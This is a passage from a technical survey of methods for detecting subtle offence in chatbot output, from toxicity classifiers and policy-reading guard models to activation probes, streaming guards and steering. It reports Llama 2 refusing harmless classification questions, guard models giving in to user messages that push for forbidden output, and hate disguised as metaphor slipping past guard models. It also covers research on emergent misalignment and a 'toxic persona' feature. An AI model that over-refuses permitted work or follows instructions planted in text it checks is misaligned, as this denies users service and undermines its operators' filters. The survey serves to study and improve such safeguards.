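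The remedy seems to have helped but not solved the problem. In the 2024 audit, OpenAI's service appeared the least biased of the five when the researchers swapped group names. But "gay" and "muslim" were still among the words that contributed most to its false alarms on ToxiGen.

Chien and colleagues gave users some control over the threshold without changing the classifier. Their chatbot showed every answer that scored below 0.35 on Perspective and blocked every answer at 0.7 or above. For scores in between, it told the user which phrase had triggered the filter, offered to show the answer, and asked whether to filter such phrases in future. They tested this with 30 volunteers at Google DeepMind, of whom 27 passed an attention check. Everyone who got the offer chose to see the answer, and in 68% of cases they also relaxed the filter. The filter triggered 2.4 times per conversation, compared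 with 4.8 times with a fixed threshold.

That drop is hardly surprising, since users could switch the filter off for any phrase they had approved. The volunteers also came from staff groups interested in responsible AI and may be more patient with such questions than the public. Still, the approach suits reclaimed words in a private chat, where the user can decide what is acceptable, but not a bot that posts in public, where other people also have to read what one person approved.

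### The classifiers that replace Perspective

Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative. Anyone can download it, and an operator who keeps a copy avoids silent retraining. But its developers trained it on data from three public Jigsaw competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18.

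OpenAI's current moderation service, omni-moderation, is free and returns scores for 13 categories. *Bye Bye Perspective API* objects that its standard name always refers to the latest model, so the service could change without explanation, as Perspective did. Researchers can avoid this by requesting a fixed version, as long as OpenAI keeps it available. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) requested one from September 2024 in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*.

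Becker and colleagues compared these classifiers on nearly 8,000 texts about 34 identity groups, all written by language models and labelled by people. They also used a set of human-written posts. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both precision and recall are high.

| Classifier | Precision, generated text | Recall, generated text | F1, generated text | F1, human posts |
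|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.770 | 0.873 | 0.819 | 0.484 |
| omni-moderation | 0.823 | 0.854 | 0.838 | 0.520 |
| Detoxify (Unbiased version) | 0.727 | 0.917 | 0.811 | 0.593 |
| TweetHate | 0.865 | 0.825 | 0.844 | 0.663 |

An operator who screens generated text for hate speech would therefore lose little or nothing by giving up Perspective. However, the figures for generated text are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose each classifier's threshold to maximise F1 on the same texts. Results also varied with the model that wrote the texts. Omni-moderation's F1 was 0.94 for GPT-3.5's texts and 0.66 for GPT-4's, partly because 72% of the GPT-3.5 texts were hateful and only 30% of the GPT-4 texts were.

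A threshold that works well overall can still work badly for one group. With the thresholds that Becker and colleagues chose, Perspective correctly flagged 87 texts aimed at gay people and wrongly flagged 508 others, a precision of about 15%. One of the wrongly flagged texts begins "Gay people are awesome". Almost every other classifier had the same problem, which disappeared with the thresholds from an earlier study. Anyone who switches from Perspective has to choose a new threshold, since 0.7 on one classifier does not correspond to 0.7 on another. They should check the false alarms for each group before settling on it.

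*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) reports that a newer model, Jev, matched or exceeded Detoxify's F1 on two sets of about 14,000 offensive posts each. Jev generally ranked posts better when it was also given five similar posts with their labels. An operator could use such examples to correct a recurring error without retraining the model. However, the 2024 audit classed one of the two sets, HateXplain, as explicit, so the result provides little evidence of how well Jev detects subtle offence.

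*SoftHateBench* tested three encoder-based classifiers on subtle offence. On average, they caught 57% of the original hateful posts but only 17% of the versions rewritten as reasonable-sounding arguments. The average fell to 11% when the rewritten text also referred to the targeted group indirectly, and to 7% when disclaimers and hints disguised the hostility as well. The best classifier's detection rate fell from 78% to 17%.

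Some of those misses may have been correct decisions. When three people checked a sample, they agreed that a hostile view was recognisable in 85% of the plainest rewritten texts but only 64% of the most disguised ones. The best classifier's 17% is still far below either figure. The benchmark does not measure false alarms, so a classifier could score higher just by flagging more arguments about immigration or religion, including fair ones.

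## Language models that judge offence and explain it

A toxicity classifier returns only a score, but a language model can also describe what a text implies about people. Developers use language models as detectors in two main ways. A guard model compares a text with a written safety policy and returns a verdict. An explaining model first writes whom the text targets, which stereotype it relies on and what it implies, and then decides whether it is offensive.

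### From a written policy to a verdict

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model that anyone can download and that applies whatever policy the operator writes. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with ROOST, a maker of open-source moderation tools, recommends that a policy contain instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not break it, and four to six short borderline examples.

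Suppose the operator of the book bot wants to stop demeaning generalisations. The instructions list the fields the model should return, and the definitions explain what a demeaning generalisation is. The criteria forbid any text that states or implies that a group is inferior, even through a joke or comparison. They allow text that merely mentions a group or quotes an insult to criticise it. The examples could include "You throw like a girl" as a violation and "as brave as a woman who has raised five children" as acceptable.

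The operator's program sends the policy as the system message and the bot's draft as the user message. The model writes its reasoning in one channel and its answer in another. For the *Hamlet* remark, a correct answer in the guide's format could look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| violation | 1 |
| policy category | D2 (implied by comparison) |
| confidence | medium |
| rationale | The simile treats women as the standard case of being irrational. |

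The program reads the first field and withholds the post. If the verdict is wrong, the operator can use the category to find which rule to rewrite. An operator in a hurry can ask for only a 0 or 1, but according to the guide, the model reasons more carefully when it has to give a rationale.

A chatbot's operator can give the judging model the user's request as well as the chatbot's answer. The guide's sample policy, which is about spam, has one label for what the text contains and another for what the user wanted. Two such labels could show that a user requested an antisemitic poem even when the answer reads as an odd poem about a banker.

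### Policies fixed in training and policies read at run time

Other guard models learn their policy during training. OpenAI calls them "prebaked" and gives Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma as examples. *RePolicy* (2026) and *AdaGuard* (2026) each compare several guard models and describe what they return. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) presents a model with built-in categories that also accepts a custom policy.

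| Guard model | Where the policy comes from | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | training | safe or unsafe, then the categories of harm |
| Qwen3Guard | training | safe, controversial or unsafe |
| DynaGuard | the operator's prompt | pass or fail |
| YuFeng-XGuard | training, or the operator's prompt | a category, with an explanation on request |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | the operator's prompt | whatever format the policy specifies |

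A model with a fixed policy saves the operator from writing one, and its answers are short. In *RealGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 4 used three or four output tokens and took 62 milliseconds per check. Its weighted F1 on chatbot responses was only 64%, slightly below the 65% of the smaller Llama Guard 3. Both scores cover every kind of harm in the test sets, not just offence.

A model that reads its policy at run time suits an operator with unusual standards. Kazemi, for example, allows scatological swearing but not "crazy" as an insult. He could write that policy in two sentences, add an exception for "crazy golf", and revise it the next day without retraining the model. Pasting such a policy into the prompt of a fixed-policy model does not have the same effect. *AdaGuard* reports that Qwen3Guard still judged by its own categories when given the operator's policy.

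This flexibility also makes the policy itself a source of error. The guide advises against words such as "generally" and suggests 400 to 600 tokens as the best length, since a longer policy can make the model less accurate. Adding more policies to the same prompt also lowers accuracy a little.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports how often the models got every policy right when several applied at once. The larger safeguard model did so for 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5 and 32.5% for the general model from which OpenAI built it. These figures understate accuracy on individual policies, because a single mistake makes the whole text count as wrong. If a model judged seven policies independently, with 90% accuracy on each, it would get all seven right for only 48% of texts. OpenAI does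 not report the number of policies, so readers cannot calculate the accuracy on a single policy from the 46.3% figure.

OpenAI also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can beat a model that reasons from a policy. An operator with one stable definition of offence and plenty of labelled outputs may therefore be better off training a classifier.

Unlike a word list, a guard model may also follow instructions in the text it checks. OpenAI tested the safeguard models as chatbots, with user messages that tried to make them output a phrase the system message had forbidden. The larger model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, both less often than the general models they were based on. Checking a post is a different task from chatting, but the result matters for a bot that repeats text from strangers' profiles, as Grok did.

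### Stating the implied claim before judging

The idea of writing out what a text implies comes from Social Bias Frames, which Maarten Sap and colleagues introduced in 2020. Their annotators recorded whether a post was offensive, which group it targeted and what it implied about that group. The resulting corpus contains posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites, according to *Please note that I'm just an AI* (Dönmez, Vu and Falenska, 2024). Three people labelled each post, and pairs of them agreed on whether it was offensive 76% of the time. In 2021, *Latent Hatred* trained models to generate the target group and the implied statement.

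The method gives women as the target of the *Hamlet* remark and "women are irrational" as the stereotype. The implied claim is that a person who becomes emotional has sunk to a state that is normal for women. Once a model has written this down, it can judge the remark much more easily because the insult is now explicit.

The order of explanation and verdict matters because a model that explains first bases its verdict partly on that explanation. A good explanation can therefore correct a verdict that would have been wrong, while a bad one can introduce an error. For example, a model asked what "as brave as a woman who has raised five children" implies could wrongly answer that it implies women are usually timid, and then judge the compliment offensive on that basis.

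### Veale's questions to ChatGPT

Veale tried ChatGPT as a judge of offence in early 2023, when it ran on GPT-3.5, and got similar answers in mid-2024. He told it that a friend had made the *Hamlet* remark, and asked what the friend had meant and whether the remark was offensive. ChatGPT connected the remark with "stereotypically feminine emotions" and suggested that the friend might be generalising about gender. It gave no firm verdict and recommended talking to the friend.

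Veale also asked ChatGPT about the colour tweet for which Twitter had suspended @BotOnBotAction. ChatGPT flagged "redneck-red" and "ass-brown" as derogatory and identified the allusion to drugs in "Lebowski-weed-green". When Veale told it to be subjective and rate the tweet from 0 to 10, it gave "around a 6 or 7". It gave a joke about the Irish famine an 8 or 9.

Veale admits that a rating of 6 or 7 may seem too high, but points out that it matches Twitter's decision. The match is weak support, since Twitter never explained what in the tweet had broken its rules. His better argument is that ChatGPT's answer, unlike Twitter's notice, referred to particular words in the tweet, so an author could answer the objection or fix the text. Veale disagreed with the rating of the famine joke but still respected the reasoning.

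The trial shows that a chatbot from 2023 could explain a subtle insult when someone pointed it out. It doesn't show how often ChatGPT would notice one unaided, because the questions hinted at the answer. "Were they being offensive?" suggests offence, and "Why is it hurtful to Irish people", a follow-up about the famine joke, assumes it. Veale also chose every text because it might offend, so the trial can't measure false positives. A program that replied "some people may find this offensive" to every text would have done almost as well.

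A fairer trial would pair each remark with a similar but harmless one, such as "I only became as emotional as the rest of the audience after I saw *Hamlet*". The researcher would ask the same neutral question about each sentence in a fresh conversation and decide in advance what rating counts as offensive. Without ratings for harmless texts, nobody can tell whether a 6 is high. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) found in *Don't Go To Extremes* that language models were overly sensitive when judging implicit hate speech, and that their stated confidence was a poor guide to how often they were right.

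### The same question about harmless posts

Dönmez and colleagues tested 16 language models in this way. They used 4,347 posts from the Social Bias Frames corpus, some offensive and some harmless, and a separate set of 182 on microaggressions (small, often subtle slights). They used three different wordings to ask whether each post was offensive, and averaged the results. The table covers five of the models.

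| Model | Main set: offensive posts flagged | Main set: harmless posts passed | Microaggressions: offensive posts flagged | Microaggressions: harmless posts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89% | 83% | 81% | 86% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84% | 80% | 79% | 88% |
| Mistral 7B | 59% | 86% | 66% | 85% |
| Vicuna 33B | 92% | 15% | 91% | 12% |
| Llama 2 13B | 16% | 17% | 32% | 25% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the same family as the model Veale questioned, missed about a fifth of the microaggressions and flagged about an eighth of the harmless posts, a respectable but far from perfect result. Some of these posts may have been in its training data, since they came from public websites. Vicuna 33B caught more offensive posts than GPT-4 but also flagged nearly all the harmless ones. The better models still relied on swear words, flagging more posts with profanity and fewer with stereotypes than the human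 annotators did.

Llama 2 13B failed differently. It refused to answer in 48% of cases on average, often because it treated a question about an insult as a request for one. In other cases it repeated the post or objected that the post was hypothetical. Profanity made such unusable answers more common. An operator then has to decide how to handle text without a verdict. Blocking it would withhold harmless outputs, but publishing it would let through some of the crudest ones. In 2026, *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* still lists refusals as a problem when a language model has to process obvious malice.

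The wording of the question also affected the results. Llama 2 13B refused 34% of the time with one wording and 63% with another. Wording made little difference to the GPT models, but the other models' scores varied more on microaggressions than on the main set. Operators therefore most need to test several prompts when checking for subtle offence.

*Leveraging the Potential of Prompt Engineering for Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports a more extreme case in Bengali. It prompted Llama 2 7B to sort texts into hate and non-hate, then replaced those two labels with metaphors. With "summer" and "winter" as the labels, the F1 score rose from 73.4% to 95.9%. The researchers attribute the gain to the word "hate" biasing the model's answers. The best of many wordings will look better on the texts used to choose it than on new ones, but a gap of 22 points is too large to ignore. Any report of whether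 a model can detect hate speech in a language therefore needs to specify the prompt.

### Telling the model how insults are disguised

*Cracking the Code* tested whether explaining coded language in a prompt helps models detect hateful posts. It covered six types of coding: irony, metaphor, pun, abbreviation, idiom and argot (the private vocabulary of a group). The researchers prompted three small language models to label texts as implicit hate or neutral, with and without names, explanations and examples of the six types in the prompt. They also trained a simple classifier on the numbers inside the language model, instead of using the model's written answer.

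The table gives F1 scores for the Chinese-tuned version of Llama 2 13B on one Chinese and two English datasets. ISHate is the dataset of Ocampo and colleagues. The last row, added here, gives the scores a program would get by flagging every text, assuming that the test sets had the same proportion of offensive texts as the full datasets.

| Method | ToxiCN (Chinese) | Latent Hatred | ISHate |
|---|---|---|---|
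| Prompt alone | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Prompt with the six types, best version | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Classifier on internal numbers | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Classifier with the six types, best version | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Flagging every text | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.12 |

The prompted model did no better than a program that flags everything, and on Latent Hatred it did worse. Explaining the six types helped on Latent Hatred but made almost no difference on the other two datasets. The classifier, which used the same language model, did far better, so the model's internal numbers contained information about implicit hate that its answers did not reflect. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to prompting, because the classifier had learned from thousands of labelled texts.

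Giving the model more information about how hate is disguised also caused false alarms. In one Chinese post, the writer laughed at someone's signature with "xswl", a common abbreviation that means roughly "LOL", and the model labelled the post implicit hate. A prompt about abbreviations that hide hatred can lead the model to treat an innocent abbreviation as evidence of hate.

These models date from 2023, and newer ones handle Chinese wordplay better. In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, Wan, Li and Huang (2026) collected Chinese restaurant and shop reviews in which customers hid their complaints from the owners. For example, "newspaper eat" in Chinese sounds like "not tasty" spoken quickly. Given a definition and examples, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 detected coded reviews with F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.78, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.46. The models had to detect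 that a review contained coded language, which is easier than deciding whether a coded remark demeans anyone.

### Shallow, targeted and context-dependent cases

*Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, from August 2026, uses a different method for each of its three kinds of comment. A small model judges shallow comments directly. For targeted comments, which allude to a person, place or event, a large language model first writes an explanation. The prompt does not suggest that the comment is hateful, because that could lead the model, as Veale's questions did. A small model then judges the comment and the explanation together. For context-dependent comments, a large model infers the missing background using written rules that other language models had revised after mistakes on ten training examples.

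The table gives this system's accuracy for each kind of comment and overall. It also gives the overall accuracy of GPT-4 with five examples in its prompt.

| Dataset | Shallow | Targeted | Context-dependent | Overall | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames (English) | 81.6% | 84.5% | 80.9% | 82.3% | 75.4% |
| Latent Hatred (English) | 63.7% | 81.2% | 68.1% | 69.6% | 64.5% |
| State ToxiCN (Chinese) | 79.5% | 74.9% | 69.5% | 74.7% | 71.9% |
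| ProsCons (Chinese) | 89.8% | 93.4% | 91.0% | 91.3% | 82.9% |

On two of the four datasets, the small model was least accurate on the shallow comments, which were supposed to be easy because their meaning lies on the surface. Judging them with the method for context-dependent comments instead raised accuracy by 4 to 7 points on three datasets but lowered it by more than 13 points on ProsCons.

The figures for targeted comments probably overstate how well the system would work in a live chatbot. The small model in that branch labelled the test comments itself and then trained further on those labels. It did not use the true labels, but this extra training needs a large batch of comments, and a chatbot has to check each answer as it appears.

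Accuracy also depended on the language model. GPT-4 gave the highest accuracy on the English datasets, while DeepSeek-V3 did better on both Chinese ones, by 10 points on ProsCons. Two of the system's errors on Chinese text resemble those of much simpler detectors. It flagged a comment that praised a gamer for playing "like a maniac", because the harsh words outweighed the praise. It also judged a comment inoffensive that said a woman who was promoted quickly "must really know how to communicate with male bosses", because the polite wording hid the insinuation.

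### Metaphors that pass as small talk

*Sheep's Skin, Wolf's Deeds* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies hateful statements recast as metaphors, such as a wish for an all-white community presented as talk about a garden of white roses. GPT-4o often misinterpreted such texts and produced approving responses. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard, which developers use to catch what a chatbot misses, often classified the texts as harmless.

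Zeng and colleagues object that most tests warn the model that a text may be hateful, which nobody does in an ordinary conversation. They therefore tested the models with and without such a warning. Their objection also applies to Veale's questions and to any prompt about whether a remark is offensive. It is less serious for a guard model, which is used only to check every output for offence.

Metaphorical hate is rare in existing data. In the seven datasets that Ocampo and colleagues combined, 4.2% of the texts were implicit hate speech and only 0.9% also used a rhetorical device such as metaphor. HateBERT, a classifier built for abusive language, had an F1 of 0.83 on implicit hate in general but 0.04 on implicit hate that used such devices. Some of that gap may be due to rarity, since a few false alarms can outnumber the correct detections when there are few cases to find.

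Three annotators had to agree that each metaphor in the new test conveyed the original hateful message, but they knew the study's purpose and could compare the metaphor with its source. A guard model is given only the text about roses, which a gardening chatbot could also plausibly produce. A careful human reader given only the metaphors might therefore have missed some of the same ones.

### Naming a group and swapping it

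The opposite error is to flag text as insulting just because it names a group. Both *Latent Hatred* and *Cracking the Code* report such false alarms, and *Cracking the Code* found them more often when the prompt contained more information about ways to disguise an insult.

Language models also score the same hateful sentence differently depending on the group it names. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When to Invoke*, replaced the group named in hateful sentences with other groups and asked a model for the probability that each version was hateful. In their illustration, the same sentence scores 0.88 about Black people, 0.69 about white people and 0.82 about immigrants. With GPT-3.5 Turbo on Latent Hatred, the variance of a sentence's scores across groups averaged between 0.11 and 0.12, which corresponds to a typical distance from the mean of about 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. Differences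 that large could easily put a sentence above a threshold for hate when it names one group and below it when it names another.

Their remedy is a second prompt that tells the model to ignore the group when judging the sentence and to keep the scores within 0.02 of each other. The variance then fell to about 0.00007, but this is little evidence of fairness. To avoid identical scores, the prompt also tells the model to add −0.01, 0 and +0.01 in turn, and those three numbers alone have a variance of 0.000067. The experiment mainly confirms that the model followed the instruction. A program that gave every sentence 0.5 would have had no variance, and the experiment did not measure whether the scores became more accurate.

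Equal scores for different groups are not always the right goal either, since the human judges in Lommel and colleagues' study often changed their own verdicts when the group changed. Equal scores suit a sentence such as "They should not be allowed to live here", which is hostile whoever "they" are. But to recognise a stereotype such as the one about Jews and finance, a detector needs to know which group it is about, and forcing the scores to be equal would remove that knowledge.

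### Explanations written after the verdict

An explanation is useful to an operator only if it gives the actual reasons for the decision. YuFeng-XGuard outputs its verdict in the first token and generates an explanation afterwards if asked. Its developers call the explanation a transparent justification that makes the system easier to audit. The explanation can help a reader check the verdict but cannot have influenced it.

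*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents LR-Guard, a model that reasons in internal numbers instead of words. After the verdict, an add-on can turn those numbers into readable text without affecting the decision. This explanation is somewhat more likely to reflect the model's actual reasoning, since it starts from the same numbers that produced the verdict. But the add-on could still produce a tidy argument that the model never used.

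When a model writes its reasoning before its verdict, as gpt-oss-safeguard does, the reasoning can affect the verdict but may still be unsound. OpenAI warns that the model's reasoning can contain invented material, including statements that do not reflect the policy it was given.

An operator can test an explanation by changing the part of the text it refers to. If a model flags the *Hamlet* remark for comparing the speaker to a woman, it should not flag the version about the rest of the audience. If it flags both, the comparison with women was not the reason, or at least not the only one.

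### Time and hardware

This reasoning is slower than running a classifier. In *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, a small classifier took 0.05 seconds per English comment, the system with three methods took 1.84 seconds, and a rival system in which language models argue about possible hateful meanings took 6.40 seconds. The last two figures include the time to contact an outside service. Even the slowest method is fast enough for a book bot that posts ten times a day. A chatbot that gives a million answers a day would need about 74 of the slowest checks running in parallel all day, but one copy of the small classifier could keep up.

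Most of the computation goes into writing out the reasoning. *RealGuard* replaced written reasoning with internal numbers, as LR-Guard does, and cut the number of reasoning steps by a factor of 82 to 167. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model has 117 billion parameters but uses 5.1 billion for each token, and it fits on a single H100, a data-centre chip. A company can afford to run it, but most people who run a bot as a hobby can't. OpenAI runs its internal version only on texts that smaller classifiers have picked out, and sometimes lets the check finish after the user has received the answer.

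## Warning signs inside the generating model

Word lists, toxicity classifiers and most guard models check a text after the generator has finished it. But a language model computes many internal values before it produces each word, and some of these can indicate that an insult is coming. Developers can use them to stop a reply midway or steer it towards other words.

### Probabilities, activations and probes

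The simplest signal is the probability of the next word. Suppose a chatbot has written "You talk like an", and the model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.5. A program that adds up the probabilities of all the words on a list of offensive terms can raise an alarm before the model picks the next word. But it would miss the *Hamlet* remark, as would any method that relies on a word list.

Activations contain more information about meaning. An activation is one of the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. Each of the model's layers produces a list of activations, h, for every token, and the last layer's list determines the probabilities of the next token. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes such a list as its input:

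score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

This is the formula that a toxicity classifier's final layer uses, with w · h as shorthand for the weighted sum. But the classifier needs its own encoder to produce h. A probe uses the h that the generating model already computes, so the check adds almost no computation.

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) asked a version of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, without safety training to respond to toxic comments. They averaged the model's activations over each reply and trained each probe on 500 replies. Layer 20 of 34 gave the best results. After they fine-tuned the model on toxic comments in the ordinary way, newly trained probes scored a toxic reply above a harmless one about 96% of the time.

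The labels came from a Detoxify classifier, however, so the probes learned to predict Detoxify's labels. If Detoxify rated a subtle insult as harmless, the probe was trained to classify it as harmless too. Probes might still generalise beyond their labels, but the experiment had no human judgements that could show whether any did.

Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin (2025), in *HatePrototypes*, tested whether activations can be used to detect subtle offence. They averaged the activations for hateful texts and for harmless ones, then classified each new text by which average its activations were closer to. With a small version of Llama Guard, this raised the F1 score, averaged over the hateful and harmless classes, from 52% to 70% on the Social Bias Frames corpus and from 53% to 62% on Latent Hatred. As in *Cracking the Code*, the activations were a better guide to subtle hate than the model's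 own verdicts. But the models were processing people's posts, so the result may not hold for a model that is writing a subtle insult.

Small classifiers trained on other datasets recognised only 40% to 58% of the incitement in Latent Hatred, some of which sounds like encouragement, and they often missed irony. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that implicit hate takes more layers to recognise than explicit hate, but their figures only partly support this. One of their two main models needed an average of 8.5 of its 12 layers for Latent Hatred, fewer than for either explicit dataset.

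### Guards that stop a reply midway

Most chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it. If the operator checks only the finished answer, the user may read an insult before the check catches it. A streaming guard avoids this by classifying each token as it is generated.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a guard that computes, after each token, the probability that the reply so far is unsafe. It stops the reply if this probability reaches 0.975 once or 0.70 on two tokens in a row. With scores of 0.10, 0.75, 0.40, 0.72 and 0.81, it would let the reply continue past the isolated 0.75 and stop it at the fifth token. The check takes 0.37 milliseconds per token when one H100 chip monitors 64 replies at once.

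A streaming guard can appear to work while judging only the prompt. Lenin and colleagues tested theirs on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, and the first version got only 13.9% of the pairs right. In its training data, 98% of the unsafe replies were unsafe from the first token, so it could learn to judge the prompt rather than the reply. Such a guard would cut off a polite answer to a rude user. The researchers then trained it on 106,043 more replies, including many that turned harmful partway through, and its average F1 on six test sets rose from 72.8% to 83.6%.

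A streaming guard also can't see the words that come next, as *FreoStream* (2026) points out. "I became as emotional as a woman" could continue with "who has just buried her son", which changes the meaning. If the guard stops the reply at "woman", it may block a harmless sentence, but if it waits, the user may read a sexist one. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard scores about two points lower than the version that checks complete replies, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025).

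In *NExT-Guard* (2026), people marked the first unsafe token in each of 300 replies. Two streaming guards, one of them Qwen3Guard's, tended to stop before that point, which suggests that they were reacting to keywords. *SentGuard* (2026) instead checks each sentence before releasing it. This delays the text slightly but seems better suited to subtle offence, because an implied insult is often clear only from the whole sentence. This remains untested, since the published scores for these guards do not separate subtle insults from other kinds of harm.

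### Features for a toxic persona

Unlike a probe, which can find only what its labels describe, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at any time. Each feature corresponds to a direction, or particular pattern, in the activations, and researchers work out what it represents from the texts that activate it most.

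Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used this method in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) to study why fine-tuning on flawed code or bad advice can make a model malicious in general. They ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after such fine-tuning, and ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activation had increased. They then amplified each of the top 1,000 in the original model to find which caused misaligned answers. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", responded mainly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made GPT-4o write like a comic villain, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

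The increase in this feature separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones in Wang and colleagues' comparison. It also gave an early warning, becoming more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, whereas tests of the models' answers first found misalignment at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. However, the feature is a warning sign about a model as a whole, and the researchers did not test it as a filter for individual outputs.

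The evidence on subtle offence is indirect. The texts that most activated the toxic persona were openly toxic, but several of the ten most influential features responded to sarcasm and one to understatement, both of which can carry a subtle insult. However, a sarcasm feature does not distinguish a sarcastic insult from a sarcastic joke about the weather. The understatement feature became more active in models trained on subtly wrong advice, but such advice, for example a dangerous health tip that sounds plausible, need not demean anyone.

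*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar features in four open models. Amplifying one of them in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. In Gemma 2 9B, the strongest feature was for "prescriptive gender morality", which seems closer to the sexism of the *Hamlet* remark than a villain's threats are. But Vetter and colleagues also measured misalignment, so it is unclear whether the feature would respond to a polite sexist simile.

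Anthropic's persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, require no autoencoder. The researchers prompted a model to show a trait, such as being evil, and then to avoid it. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gives a direction for that trait. If the activations lie far along this direction before the model answers, the answer is more likely to show the trait. Wehner and Fritz note that such vectors can be used to control traits as well as monitor them. But the main traits studied were evil, sycophancy and hallucination, so success with these is little evidence that the method can detect subtle prejudice.

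### Steering with DExperts

A developer can also use such signals to change what the model writes, which is a form of inner regulation. DExperts, a method that Liu, Sap and colleagues published in 2021, adjusts the probability of every candidate word with the help of two more language models. The "expert" has had extra training on non-toxic comments and the "anti-expert" on toxic ones. At each step, the program computes

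P(word) ∝ P_base(word) × (P_expert(word) / P_anti(word))^α

The symbol ∝ means that the program then rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and α sets the strength of the steering. Suppose the text so far is "You talk like an", α is 1.5, and there are only three candidates:

| Word | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | (Expert / anti-expert)^1.5 | Times base | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
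| idiot | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.192 | 0.096 | 0.058 |
| engineer | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.953 | 1.186 | 0.719 |
| actor | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.837 | 0.367 | 0.223 |

The probability of "idiot" falls from 50% to about 6%. DExperts works here because its two additional models give the word different probabilities. But after "as emotional as a", they may give "woman" the same probability. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 1, and DExperts does nothing specific to make the word less likely.

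Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, repeated the method on GPT-2 Small, with α set to 1.5. They tested it first with prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, then with prompts from ToxiGen, which are meant to elicit implicit hate. They counted an output as safe if its toxicity score was below 0.5.

| Model and prompts | Outputs rated safe | Average time per output |
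|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ordinary prompts | 95.8% | 0.2 seconds |
| GPT-2 with DExperts, ordinary prompts | 100% | 2.0 seconds |
| GPT-2 with DExperts, implicit-hate prompts | 98.5% | 3.2 seconds |

Perspective graded all three rows. Its scores are reasonable evidence that DExperts removed overt offence from the second row, but they cannot establish that the third row is 98.5% free of implicit hate. Any subtle insult that Perspective misses counts as a safe output, so a model could get a perfect score by replacing slurs with polite stereotypes.

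The 98.5% is uncertain, as a rough calculation shows. In the 2024 audit, Perspective flagged about 25% of ToxiGen's toxic statements and 1.2% of its harmless ones. At those rates, if Perspective flagged 1.5% of the outputs, about 1.3% would be offensive. But Perspective caught only about 3% of GPT-3.5's implicitly toxic replies. At that rate, and with no false alarms, about 45% of the outputs would be offensive. Human judges would have to read the outputs to determine the actual share. Surana and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective may struggle with implicit hate, yet they treat the 98.5% as a safety rate.

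They also report no ToxiGen result for GPT-2 without DExperts, so readers cannot tell how much the method helped. Output length can explain the longer time in the last row. These outputs could run to 30 tokens instead of 20, which alone would raise the time from 2.0 to 3.0 seconds at the same speed per token. The researchers suggest instead that DExperts does more work on difficult prompts.

The tenfold delay on ordinary prompts is a more serious obstacle for a chatbot. Running three models of the same size should take roughly three times as long as running one, so a more efficient implementation could probably reduce the delay.

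### Removing toxic directions

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, steered a model without running two other models alongside it. They generated continuations of 2,000 prompts that tend to produce toxic text, and scored each continuation with a toxicity classifier. They then hid one token at a time and labelled a token toxic if hiding it lowered the score enough. For each toxic token, they calculated which changes to the last layer's activations would most affect its probability. From these calculations they extracted a few shared directions, which form a "toxicity subspace".

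During generation, the program reduces the part of the activations that lies in this subspace:

h_new = h − βPh

Ph is the part of h inside the subspace. The program removes a fraction β of Ph from h, where β is greater than 0 and at most 1. If h is (3, 4) and the only toxic direction is (1, 0), then Ph is (3, 0). With β at 0.5, the new activations are (1.5, 4).

The table gives average toxicity scores on difficult prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

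| Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.39% | 31.39% | 7.71 | 9.19 |
| Mistral-7B-SFT | 39.29% | 25.94% | 8.96 | 12.18 |
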